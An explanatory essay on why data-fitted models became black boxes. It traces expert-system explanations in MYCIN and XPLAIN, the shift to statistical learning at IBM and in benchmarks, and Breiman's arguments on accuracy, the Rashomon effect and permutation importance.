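# Why models learned from data became black boxes, and how post-hoc explanation tries to open them

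## Expert systems and the explanations they gave

In statistics and artificial intelligence, a model is a function that takes a description of one case and returns an output, such as a diagnosis, a price or the next word of a sentence. The description is a list of input variables, called features, such as a patient's age, a word or the brightness of a pixel. A model with d features is usually written y = f(x₁, …, x_d). Explaining a model means telling people how f gets from the features to y, and how hard that is depends a great deal on what kind of function f is.

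A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If risk = 0.03 × age + 0.8 × smoker − 2, where smoker is 1 or 0, then smoking adds 0.8 to the score at any age, and anyone can see that from the formula. A decision tree is a sequence of tests on single features (is the patient over 60?), and each answer leads to another test or to a final output. A neural network computes many weighted sums, puts each one through a simple nonlinear function, and uses the results as inputs to further sums, layer after layer. A computer, not a person, sets the weights of a modern neural network through training, adjusting them until the network's outputs fit a set of example cases. Since a model can do well on those examples by memorising them, researchers judge it by its test error, the error on cases kept out of training.

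An interpretable model is simple enough to read directly, such as a short rule list, a small tree or a linear formula with few terms. With a black box, people can observe the outputs but cannot follow how the model reaches them, even if they can see every parameter. A post-hoc explanation describes a trained model's behaviour without changing the model. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour on all inputs, and a local explanation covers a single prediction. The two can differ a lot. For example, income may be the most important feature in a bank's model overall but have nothing to do with the refusal of one particular applicant.

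Programs could explain their output before most of this vocabulary existed. In the 1970s and 1980s, much of applied AI research went into expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from if-then rules their builders wrote down from human experts. Models fitted to data later displaced them. An expert system could print the rules behind its advice, so nobody had to guess what it had done. But people who tried to learn from the printouts found much missing.

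### MYCIN and its rules

The standard example is MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on the likely cause of an infection and which drugs to give. The original version had 200 rules, according to *Details of the Consultation System*, a description of its design. Each rule has a premise and an action. In Rule 009, the example used in *Methods for Generating Explanations* by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, the premise is that the organism's Gram stain (a laboratory dye test that sorts bacteria into two groups) is negative and its shape is a coccus, or sphere. The action is to conclude that there is evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism is *Neisseria*.

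The 0.8 is a certainty factor. It is the physicians' estimate of how strongly they would believe the conclusion if the premise were definitely true, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If the premise is uncertain, the program lowers the factor in proportion. When two rules support the same conclusion with strengths a and b, the program combines them as a + b(1 − a), so each new piece of evidence closes part of the remaining distance to 1.

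One published consultation shows this arithmetic. The physician had entered *E. coli* as a possibility with certainty 0.3, and three rules then raised the running total to 0.47, 0.55 and finally 0.74. The last, Rule 003, must have contributed about 0.42, because 0.55 + 0.42 × 0.45 comes to 0.74. Rule 003 carries a certainty factor of 0.9, so its premise had a certainty of a little under one half.

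MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining, starting from the goal and working back to the facts. To identify an organism, for example, the rule interpreter (the part of the program that ran the rules) collected every rule whose action assigned an identity and tested them in turn. If a premise depended on a missing fact, finding that fact became a subgoal, and the interpreter repeated the process. If no rule could supply the fact, the program prompted the physician for it. It stored a "history tree" of the goals, the rules it tried for each one, whether each rule succeeded, and the reason for any failure.

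Scott and colleagues reproduce a consultation in which the program was trying to identify "Organism-1". After fourteen questions, Rule 009 had failed and the interpreter had moved on to Rule 003, which depends on the organism's category, the broader family of bacteria. Rule 037 could supply the category, but only if the program knew whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. No rule covers that, so the program asked the user in question 15.

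The physician could answer the question or type WHY. The program then displayed the goal one level up and the rule that linked it to the question, listing the clauses it had already established separately from the one still open. Here it had established that the organism was Gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the infection also came from outside the hospital, Rule 037 would give evidence of 0.8 that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*, and weak evidence of 0.1 that it was *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Typing WHY again moved up another level, to Rule 003, which used the family to help identify the organism. Because the culture came from a normally sterile source, this rule would give evidence of 0.9 for any member of the family that matched the organism in its response to oxygen.

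HOW went in the other direction, down the tree. When the physician asked how the program had established that the organism was facultative, the screen showed that Rule 027 had given 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. When the physician asked the same about the Gram stain, the program displayed "You said so" and a pointer to question 11.

After the consultation, the physician could type questions in more or less ordinary English, including questions about conclusions the program had not reached. In one example, the user asks why it ruled out streptococcus. The program replies that only Rule 033 could have led to that conclusion, and that the rule failed because one of its clauses requires a coccus and this organism was a rod.

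### Why the trace was faithful

These displays grew out of a debugging tool. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, recounts that Shortliffe added a command that printed the current rule in LISP, the system's programming language. At the weekly meetings the group realised that physicians could use the same display if it were in English. Randall Davis then turned the command into WHY and added HOW. The builders composed every rule from a library of 60 basic functions, each with an English template, and the explanation program translated a rule by filling in the templates' blanks from the rule itself.

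The trace is faithful by construction because it shows the rules that actually ran. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. If an expert changed the 0.8 in Rule 037 to 0.6, the diagnosis and the explanation would both change automatically. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, contrasts this with "canned text", which a programmer writes in advance and attaches to each part of a program. If someone edits the program but forgets to update the text, the explanation becomes false. When the explanation comes straight from the code, Swartout writes, "consistency between explanation and code is assured".

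The guarantee covers only the program's rules, though. Scott and colleagues wrote a set of routines they called specialists, each for one type of question, and built their own knowledge of the interpreter into them rather than trying to make the explanation program read the interpreter's code. An answer about why the interpreter never tried a certain rule therefore depends partly on whether a programmer described the interpreter correctly. That description could become outdated, just as canned text can.

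Still, people wanted this sort of explanation. When the MYCIN group surveyed 200 physicians some years later, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. Tong reports in *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System* that almost all commercial expert-system shells (packages for building an expert system by adding one's own rules) had adopted MYCIN's kind of trace.

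### What the rules left out

William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations, discovered their limits when he tried to teach with them. The rules had solved problems well in several formal evaluations, so they looked like good course material, and Clancey built a tutoring program called GUIDON to present them to medical students. In *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1981) describes his complete surprise at how little the explanation facility could help a student.

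One of Clancey's examples is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight years old. A student who asks about this rule can only get it back in clear English. The program did not contain the medical reason, which is that the drug binds in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey calls this missing layer "support" knowledge. A physician who has it also knows when to break the rule, for example when an infection may kill the child and tetracycline will only stain the teeth.

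Clancey mostly doesn't blame the experts for leaving their reasoning out. When his group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. The steps between the data and the conclusion stay the same from patient to patient, so an experienced doctor doesn't need to go through them. If that's right, even a perfect record of the expert's conscious thinking would have lacked the reasons a beginner needs.

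A second gap concerned strategy, the plan behind the order of the questions. Rule 535 has five conditions: the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. If all five hold, there is evidence of 0.3 for one organism and 0.2 for another. The printed conditions look alike, but they do quite different jobs:

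- The first three set the context. Their order makes the program settle whether there is meningitis before it considers whether the meningitis is bacterial, which is a sensible way to work down from general diseases to specific ones.
- The age condition is there because the rule's author assumed that children are not alcoholics. It keeps the program from putting a silly question.
- Only the last condition is the medical evidence that the rule is about.

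The trace did not show these differences. The order of the rules was a worse problem, because nobody had chosen it. The interpreter tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the rules were numbered in the order people had entered them. So the program might bring up neurosurgery before alcoholism only because the neurosurgery rule had a lower number. The trace recorded this sequence accurately, but a student who copied it would be learning an arbitrary order.

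Even the certainty factors were less clear than they looked. Clancey found that the numbers in the causal rules generally combined a judgement of probability with a judgement of costs and benefits, in particular how important it was to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment. A reader who took 0.2 to mean "one time in five" would therefore misunderstand it. Wallis and Shortliffe make a related complaint about the drug rules in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*. MYCIN would recommend two drugs together against *Pseudomonas*, but the rule didn't mention that the drugs reinforce each other, which is the reason for combining them.

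Clancey thought that adding causes to the experts' rules would not work well for diagnosis. Many of the causal steps in an infection, such as the route an organism took through the body, cannot be observed directly, and a doctor usually infers them from the diagnosis rather than the reverse. Short associations between findings and diseases are an efficient way to reach an answer, though causal accounts are better for understanding it and checking that everything fits.

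His remedy was to separate the different kinds of knowledge. In a reworked system, NEOMYCIN, he wrote the strategy as general rules, such as one for pursuing unusual causes of a disease. He also wrote a program that restated 40 of the meningitis rules as steps in a standard story of infection: an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and produces symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, the program printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat get into the lungs and weakens the patient's defences, which is much closer to what a student wants to hear. It took many hours with the people who wrote the rules to recover what they had meant, even though every rule was in plain English.

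Southwick (1991) sums up Clancey's finding as "shallow rules give shallow explanations" in *Explaining reasoning*, a review of the field, and illustrates it with a car. A trace can show that the engine spluttered and that a rule connects spluttering with the fuel filter. But to understand the fault, the driver needs to know that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor. Readable rules gave people a faithful trace, but people could follow every line of it without understanding why the advice was good.

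### XPLAIN and the missing reasons

William Swartout, then at MIT, found the same problem in a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose useful dose is close to a poisonous one. He had earlier enabled the program to translate its own code into English. For a patient with myxedema, a thyroid disease, it correctly reported that it had added myxedema to the "reasons of reduction" and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, but much of this was bookkeeping.

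In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows use the program and ask their questions aloud. One asked why the dose was temporarily reduced. Swartout had to answer the question himself, explaining that the patient was due for surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis. The program did not contain that reason and worked without it. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* compares this to baking a cake from a recipe, which people can do successfully without knowing what the baking powder is for.

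XPLAIN was his attempt to keep the reasons by having a second program write the dosing program and record every step. The second program used a model of medical facts, mostly about causes, and a set of general methods. According to the model, low potassium in the blood makes it more likely that the wrong part of the heart will set the pace, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous rhythm. High calcium and digitalis have the same effect. One of the general methods was to give less of a drug to a patient with a finding that increases the same danger as the drug.

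The automatic programmer split the goal of administering digitalis into smaller goals. For one of these, anticipating toxicity, it compared the general method with the causal facts and found two matches, low potassium and high calcium. It wrote an if-then step for each and kept splitting goals until it reached plain arithmetic. When a physician later typed "why?" at a request for the potassium level, XPLAIN looked up the step in the stored record and printed the method along with the facts that had matched it. According to the reply, low potassium and digitalis both make a dangerous heart rhythm more likely, so the program lowers the dose if potassium is low. In another example, the patient's calcium was 13, above the threshold of 11, and the program multiplied a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20, a formula it could also print.

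These justifications are faithful in much the same way as MYCIN's traces, since the facts shown on the screen are the ones used to produce the code. Building XPLAIN also exposed a medical mistake. The old program had treated myxedema as a condition that makes patients sensitive to digitalis, like low potassium or high calcium. XPLAIN's general methods required the effects of such conditions to add together, but the effects of myxedema did not add to those of the others. Swartout went back to the literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up, which calls for a different correction. The old program's trace had displayed the mistaken step accurately, but nobody could have told from the trace that the step was wrong.

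XPLAIN reproduced major portions of the digitalis program, but not all of it. A developer had to supply any numerical weights the causal model needed, and the printed formula gives no medical reason for multiplying by 0.8 rather than 0.7. The chain of causal facts also had to end somewhere, so XPLAIN could use the fact that high calcium affects the heart's pacing but could not explain why it does. Its main limitation was that someone had to write down the medical knowledge in a suitable form before the program existed.

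Swartout also considered the reverse approach, working out the principles behind a finished program from its code. He found the idea enticing because it would apply to any program, even one written without explanation in mind. But he expected it to be hard, because the analysis would need about as much medical knowledge as XPLAIN already had, and the same code might fit more than one rationale. Post-hoc explanation of a neural network starts from a similar position, with the added difficulty that no programmer had a rationale for the individual weights.

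## Why models fitted to data replaced hand-written rules

MYCIN and XPLAIN could explain their advice only because people had first written down the medical knowledge behind it. This work was slow and never really ended, because knowledge keeps changing. Builders of expert systems called this the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Dhar (2023), in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, a history of the field, notes that experts and programmers could spend years or even decades on one system. Dhar treats the bottleneck as the reason researchers turned to models that a computer could fit to data. It was a large part of the reason, but cheaper computing and larger collections of data also contributed, as did a new way of judging models, which did the most to make them opaque.

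### XCON and the cost of upkeep

The drawbacks of hand-written rules are easiest to see in XCON, an expert system at the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC let customers choose from a wide variety of components, and some orders combined incompatible parts or omitted a necessary one. Technical editors had to check the orders, which held up production. After three attempts with conventional programs failed, John McDermott at Carnegie Mellon University built the rule-based XCON, first called R1. It corrected and completed each order and drew diagrams showing where the 90 or so components should go.

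By 1986, XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. But it needed constant attention. In *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside DEC, Polit recalls that the first version arrived in 1980 with about 750 rules, and that none of the engineers who were supposed to maintain it knew its programming language. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of any expert system.

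Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) report in *Expert Systems* that by 1986 XCON had about 3,500 rules and had taken more than 50 person-years of work. Somewhat under 40% of the added rules made major refinements to what the program already knew. About 35% dealt with new types of computer, and about 15% extended the job to tasks such as laying out cables. Existing rules also needed revision. Wright (1993) cites DEC's estimate that 40–50% of the product knowledge changed each year. If that applied evenly to 3,500 rules, about six had to be revised every working day.

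Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who helped found two expert-system companies, put the cost of maintaining DEC's expert system at $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars. He gave the figure in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), the transcript of a meeting of expert-system pioneers. The cost was about a ninth of the estimated savings, so DEC was right to keep paying. A company that stood to save less would have had a much weaker case for maintaining such a system.

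The pioneers at the meeting disagreed about why their industry had shrunk. Feigenbaum recalled asking the president of Fujitsu's laboratories in 1987 what message to take back to the United States, and the president replied, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." Paul Harmon, an analyst who had followed the industry, thought there had never been enough demand for large expert systems, and added that a set of rules went out of date within a year or two. Doug Lenat objected that the tools were too hard to use, and said that customers of one product he admired began by switching off its best features. Others blamed weak chief executives, early government funding that gave a false picture of the market, or corporate computing departments that refused to install unfamiliar software.

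Most of these people were explaining the failure of their own companies about thirty years later, so it's hard to know how much weight to give any one reason. But the bottleneck explanation fits what survived. Several vendors moved into "business rules", software that enforces a company's procedures, and Harmon had heard of a team of 300 people working on them at the bank Wells Fargo. He pointed out that this kind of knowledge was easy to capture because it was already in a rulebook. Expertise in people's heads was hard to capture, and Clancey had found that even physicians often couldn't say why they followed a rule.

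### Speech recognition at IBM

Speech is an extreme example, because nearly every English speaker can understand a spoken sentence but nobody can write down all the rules for doing it. IBM started a speech-recognition group in 1972, and Frederick Jelinek, a specialist in the mathematics of communication, took charge of it that summer. Jelinek recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009) that IBM's managers thought the group would need linguists and lent it three.

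The group treated recognition as a problem of guessing a message from a garbled signal. Let A be the recorded sound and W a possible string of words. The recogniser looks for the W that is most probable given A. By Bayes' rule, this is the string that maximises

P(A | W) × P(W).

The first factor, the acoustic model, is the probability that somebody saying these words would produce this sound. The second, the language model, is the probability that anybody would say these words at all. For example, "please write soon" and "please right soon" sound the same, so the first factor can't distinguish them. If the language model gives "please write soon" a probability a hundred times higher, the recogniser picks it without using any rule about verbs.

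At first the group used a tiny artificial grammar, for which it knew P(W) exactly. The grammar produced sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." Around 1978 the researchers moved to IBM's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and had to find P(W) for real English. One of the linguists, Stan Petrick, told them not to worry, because he would "just make a little grammar". He never did, and the phrase became a standing joke in the group.

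They counted words instead. A trigram model estimates the probability of each word from the two words before it:

f(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = count(w₁ w₂ w₃) / count(w₁ w₂).

If "as soon" occurs 200 times in the training text and "as soon as" occurs 180 times, the estimated probability that "as" follows "as soon" is 180/200 = 0.9. Multiplying the estimates for each word in a sentence gives P(W), the probability of the sentence.

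This simple version fails quickly, because people keep producing combinations of three words that never occurred in the training text. Each of these gets a probability of zero, and one zero makes the whole product zero. The recogniser could then never output the right sentence, however clearly somebody had spoken it. The group's first solution was to mix in estimates from shorter sequences:

P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃ | w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃),

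where the three λs are non-negative weights that add up to 1. Suppose the text never contains "urgent blue memo", but "memo" follows "blue" 2% of the time and makes up 0.1% of all words. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the probability is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0061. This is small, but it leaves the sentence in the running.

By 1984, the resulting system, Tangora, could recognise speech in almost real time, as the group had promised, although speakers had to pause between words and the group had to train the acoustic model on each speaker's voice. Outside IBM, the US defence research agency ARPA had funded competing projects, most of which relied on stored templates and hand-written rules. Jelinek, who was not a neutral judge, thought the best recogniser from those projects was Dragon, which two graduate students had built on a statistical model.

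The IBM researchers were sure that a grammatical language model would beat trigrams, but they wanted to extract it from data. In 1987 they commissioned the University of Lancaster to mark up the structure of a large number of English sentences. They asked for intelligent native speakers instead of linguists, since they cared most about quantity and expected the mistakes to cancel out. They also tried adding the parts of speech of the preceding words to the language model, but it didn't help.

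### The same method in translation

In the late 1980s Peter Brown, Robert Mercer and their IBM colleagues applied these statistics to translation. Brown and Mercer (2013) discuss this work in their talk *Twenty Years of Bitext*. The group treated a French sentence F as though it were an English sentence E that had been garbled, and their program looked for the E that maximises P(F | E) × P(E). P(E) is a language model of English, as in speech recognition. They estimated P(F | E) from texts that exist in both languages, using the proceedings of the Canadian Parliament. History of Information's *Peter F. Brown & Colleagues at IBM Reintroduce Statistical Machine Translation* quotes an abstract in which the group argued that its algorithms had "minimal linguistic content" and should therefore work on other pairs of languages. This addressed the bottleneck directly, because adding a language would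 mostly take more text, whereas a rule-based system needed new rules from linguists.

Many specialists thought the idea was misguided. In 1969 the linguist Noam Chomsky called the probability of a sentence "an entirely useless" notion, and Ney (2012), in *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*, recalls that most experts in language processing and AI agreed. IBM first presented its method at a conference in 1988. *whether something works*, a history of the episode, covers the dispute as it continued at another conference, in Montreal in 1992.

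Wilks (1993) concluded in *Developments in MT Research in the US* that the statistical system had done better than many sceptics thought possible but had not equalled SYSTRAN, an established rule-based system. SYSTRAN was still competing against statistical systems in an open contest in 2006, according to Koehn's *20 Years of WMT* (2025). So if Wilks was right, researchers took up statistical translation before it produced the best translations, but they could expect it to improve as they collected more text, without writing more rules.

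### Shared data and a common score

Learning from examples was an old idea by then. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) traces it to the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957. The machine sorted images of 20 by 20 pixels into two classes by computing a weighted sum of the pixels, and adjusted the weights whenever it made a mistake. By the late 1960s, researchers in pattern recognition knew most of the concepts now central to machine learning. But the founders of artificial intelligence preferred logic and symbols, and pattern recognition continued largely outside their field.

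Models fitted to data did not replace hand-written rules until the 1990s. Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that computers had been too slow, and data too scarce, for anything except heavily simplified symbolic models, and that researchers moved to learned models as both limits eased. This is plausible, and the IBM case fits it, since trigram counts are useless without a lot of text. Hardt and Recht agree about computing and data but add that researchers needed an agreed way to measure progress.

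In the late 1980s David Aha, a graduate student, set up the UCI repository, a collection of data sets anybody could download. Around the same time DARPA, formerly ARPA, funded the research programme behind TIMIT, a shared collection of recorded speech. Jelinek had urged the agency to fund a large public collection of language data, which led to the Linguistic Data Consortium. In 1992 the US Census Bureau and the standards agency NIST held a contest in reading handwritten digits and letters.

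Each benchmark came with its own training and test data. Researchers had long split data this way, but now they all used the same split, so they could rank their methods in a single list.

To take part, a team needed only a program that produced an answer for each test case. Nobody had to read the program or agree with the theory of speech or handwriting behind it. This was very useful in a field full of arguments like the one over translation, because sceptics and enthusiasts could look at the same error rate. It also meant that black boxes were judged on the same terms as models that people understood.

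### When the change happened

Tree-learning programs were already spreading in the mid-1980s, when expert systems, built from hand-written rules, were at their commercial peak. Neural networks were spreading too, after researchers rediscovered backpropagation, an efficient way to calculate how each weight affects the error. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, recalls that more than 7,500 people attended the main international AI conference in 1985, and a forecast from that year predicted that the AI market would grow almost sixfold by 1990. By 2000, the exhibition floors had nearly emptied and the predicted market had not appeared.

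Gaines also counted the books with "expert systems" in the title in one university library. Their number grew fastest from 1986 to 1992, and fewer were published after that. Books take time to write, so researchers' interest may have started to decline earlier. Gaines warns against reading the decline as simple failure, because much of the technology had become part of ordinary business software.

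Borges and Cajueiro (2023), in *Innovation and Word Usage Patterns in Machine Learning*, used a program to sort 168,757 publications from 25 journals and conferences by topic. Expert systems peaked at 17.42% of the literature in the 1990s and have since fallen to about 1.53%. The decline is too large to be an accident, but the date of the peak is less certain, because about a tenth of the collection comes from a single journal, *Expert Systems with Applications*, whose papers begin in December 1992, and very little of the collection dates from the 1980s. The falling share also doesn't necessarily mean fewer papers on expert systems, since the total number of publications grew enormously. The evidence suggests that learning from data gained ground from the mid-1980s and overtook hand-written rules in research during the 1990s.

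### Learned models that people could read

Learning from data did not require black boxes. Dhar lists if-then rules and Bayesian networks, alongside the weights of a neural network, as forms a learned model can take.

A learning program might build a decision tree for loans from the records of 100 past applicants, 30 of whom defaulted. The program tries many questions. Asking whether income is below £20,000 might give one group of 40 people with 25 defaults and another of 60 with 5. Predicting default for the first group and repayment for the second makes 15 + 5 = 20 mistakes. Asking whether the applicant is under 30 might give two groups of 50, with 16 and 14 defaults. The best prediction is then repayment for everybody, which makes 30 mistakes. The program therefore chooses the income question and repeats the search inside each group. Real programs usually score questions with a finer measure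 than the number of mistakes. The result is a set of if-then rules much like MYCIN's, produced without interviewing an expert.

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, is just as easy to read. It turns the score s of a linear model into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). With the earlier smoking formula, s = 0.03 × age + 0.8 × smoker − 2, a 50-year-old non-smoker has s = −0.5 and a risk of about 38%, while a smoker of the same age has s = 0.3 and a risk of about 57%. Smoking multiplies the odds by e⁰·⁸, or about 2.2, at every age. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. A doctor could look up how likely a cough is with and without bronchitis, and dispute the numbers.

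Like MYCIN's rules, such models leave out the reasons behind them. A learned tree, for example, contains no medical reason for any of its questions. These models can also grow too large to read. Each entry in IBM's trigram model is easy to understand, but a vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion trigrams. Still, a team that wanted a readable model could fit a small one.

Ranking models by test error gave researchers no reason to prefer readable ones. A hospital might compare a six-question decision tree that is wrong in 12% of test cases with a neural network of several thousand weights that is wrong in 11%. The network would rank first, because the ranking reflects the one-point difference in error but not the fact that a doctor can check only the tree. Dhar describes accurate prediction as the standard of knowledge in machine learning, and loss of transparency as part of the trade-off.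 A researcher who cared only about rank never needed to ask whether the more accurate model had to be less readable.

For a long time, people still chose the features. Before a model could use a medical scan, somebody had to describe it in terms such as "inflammation" or "large spots on the liver", so even an opaque model had inputs that a doctor recognised. Dhar calls this feature engineering a new bottleneck, and it was again slow and expensive human work. Deep neural networks, which have many layers, removed much of this work by learning their own features from raw data such as pixels.

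Deep networks became the dominant method after an image-recognition contest in 2012. The contest used part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with roughly a million images in 1,000 classes. Each program could make five guesses per image, and it was an error if none of them was right. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a group of deep networks, each with about 60 million weights, and averaged their predictions. The entry's error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features.

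The next year, most of the entries were deep networks. The change also appears in Borges and Cajueiro's counts, where computer vision fell from between a quarter and a third of all publications in the 1990s to about 10%. They attribute the fall to networks that learn the features vision researchers used to design.

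## Whether accurate models have to be opaque

Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who helped create the decision-tree program CART, made the best-known argument that accurate models usually have to be hard to read. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), he advised researchers to find the most accurate model first and then try to understand it, which is the plan behind post-hoc explanation. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, replies that for many important decisions a readable model would have been just as accurate. She is often right, or nearly so, about noisy tabular data, although the newest black boxes have widened the gap in accuracy. For images, speech and language, deep networks are still much more accurate than any model that people can read in full.

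### Two cultures of modelling

Breiman had spent thirteen years as a consultant on practical predictions, such as the next day's smog in Los Angeles. When he returned to university research in 1980, he found that nearly every article in the statistics journals started by assuming a formula for how nature had produced the data. A typical formula was a weighted sum of the features plus random noise. The statistician estimated the weights, checked that the formula fit the data, and drew conclusions from the weights.

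He called this the data-modelling culture and estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to it. The other 2%, along with many people outside statistics, belonged to the algorithmic-modelling culture. They treated the process that generated the data as unknown, looked for any function that predicted well, and judged it by its error on new cases.

He complained that the first culture's conclusions describe the formula, which may match nature poorly. The usual checks often failed to reveal a poor match. In his simulation with seven features, standard tests did not reject a straight-line formula until the true relationship was extremely curved.

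Models in the second culture did not have to be black boxes. One of Breiman's early successes was a readable decision tree that detected chlorine in chemical compounds from laboratory measurements with 95% accuracy. But he came to think that the most accurate models would usually be unreadable.

### The Rashomon effect

Breiman also pointed out that many different models often predict about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same crime.

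Equally accurate models can easily differ in which features they treat as important. If two blood tests, t₁ and t₂, always give the same value, the formulas 2t₁, 2t₂ and t₁ + t₂ make identical predictions, although the first two each use only one test. Many features in real data sets overlap in this way, but less exactly. With 30 features, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a linear formula, and typically many of the resulting formulas, each using a different set of features, have an error within 1% of the lowest.

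Breiman also found that removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He then trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three features, starting from different random weights each time. The runs produced 32 distinct solutions, all with about the same test error. He used these results to argue against the data modellers, since two careful statisticians could fit equally good models to the same data and reach opposite conclusions.

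### Forests against single trees

Leo Breiman's evidence that more accurate models are harder to read came mainly from random forests, a method he had developed. A random forest is a collection of perhaps 100 decision trees. The program grows each tree from a random sample of the training cases and considers only a few randomly chosen features when selecting each question in the tree. To classify a new case, the program runs it through every tree and picks the most common result.

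Voting helps because the trees make different mistakes. If three trees were each wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong only 10.4% of the time. The mistakes of real trees overlap, so the gain from each extra tree is smaller. Breiman compared forests with single CART trees on ten data sets:

| Data set | Single tree, test error (%) | Forest, test error (%) | Share of the tree's errors removed (%) |
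|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 0.062 | 0.007 | 89 |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 | 73 |
| Digits | 17.1 | 6.2 | 64 |
| Ionosphere | 11.2 | 5.5 | 51 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 | 51 |
| Satellite | 14.8 | 8.6 | 42 |
| DNA | 6.2 | 3.9 | 37 |
| Soybean | 8.6 | 5.7 | 34 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 22.0 | 28 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 | 4 |

The forest was more accurate every time, but the margin varied widely. On the letters data it removed almost three quarters of the errors. On the diabetes data the difference was 1.1 percentage points, or about eight of the 768 patients.

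Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He concluded that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors", and called this the Occam dilemma, after Occam's principle that simpler explanations are better. The table supports this for CART trees but does not include other readable models, such as better trees or formulas with curves in them.

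### Accuracy first, understanding afterwards

Breiman's solution was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why". He argued that a statistician wants reliable information about nature, and that a simple model is only one way to get it. If a complex model predicts better, it has probably captured more of what is going on, so studying it should be more informative.

To study his forests he measured how much each feature contributed to their accuracy. This measure, now usually called permutation importance, takes a trained model and some cases kept out of training:

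1. Count the model's errors on these cases.
2. Shuffle the values of one feature among the cases, so that each patient gets some other patient's value, and leave everything else alone.
3. Count the errors again. The percentage increase is the feature's importance.

If a model makes 12 errors in 100 cases and shuffling the patients' ages raises this to 18, the importance of age is (18 − 12)/12, or 50%. If shuffling a feature changes nothing, the model did not need it for these cases. The method does not use the model's internal workings, so it works equally well on a forest or a neural network.

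Breiman compared logistic regression with a random forest on records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died, using 19 features. Predicting survival for everyone would be wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression was wrong 17.4% of the time and the forest 12.3%. The logistic regression's weights suggested that features 7 and 11 mattered most, but a model using only those two was wrong 22.9% of the time, worse than predicting survival for everyone. In the forest, permutation importance identified features 12 and 17 as important. A forest using either one alone was wrong 14.3% of the time, and using both was no better because they are highly correlated.

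This example shows the value of post-hoc analysis, which found what the readable model had missed, but it also supports the view that accurate models need not be opaque. Breiman reports that logistic regression using only feature 12 had an error of 15.7%. That one-weight formula beats the full logistic regression and makes only about five more mistakes than the forest in 155 patients. The comparison makes the formula look slightly better than it should, because Breiman chose the feature after seeing the forest's results. Still, once those results had revealed the right feature, a readable model could achieve most of the forest's advantage in accuracy.

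Permutation importance also describes one model, and the Rashomon effect applies to black boxes too. Bruce Hoadley, of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, raised this objection in a comment published with Breiman's paper. He argued that if a feature is important in one accurate black box, somebody could build an equally accurate one without using that feature. Breiman agreed that importance had no satisfactory theoretical definition yet.

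Another commenter, the statistician David Cox, doubted that test error was the right standard for every problem. Test error measures performance on cases like those already collected, but people often want to know what would happen under new conditions, such as how many cancers doctors would prevent by using 10% fewer X-rays.

### The credit scorecard

Hoadley also had a counterexample to the Occam dilemma. Fair, Isaac used scorecards, which give a customer points for each of a list of characteristics and add them up. A scorecard might give 50 points for no late payments in the past year, 20 for one and none for more. Statisticians call this a generalised additive model:

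score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d).

Each f may be a curve or a set of steps, so the effect of age can rise, fall and level off. But because each f depends on a single feature, anyone can plot it and see how that feature affects the score.

One of Hoadley's scorecards had 27 characteristics and 162 weights. He tried to improve it by adding adjustments for particular groups of customers, but none helped. A colleague had built a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data, and the scorecard slightly outperformed it on the test cases.

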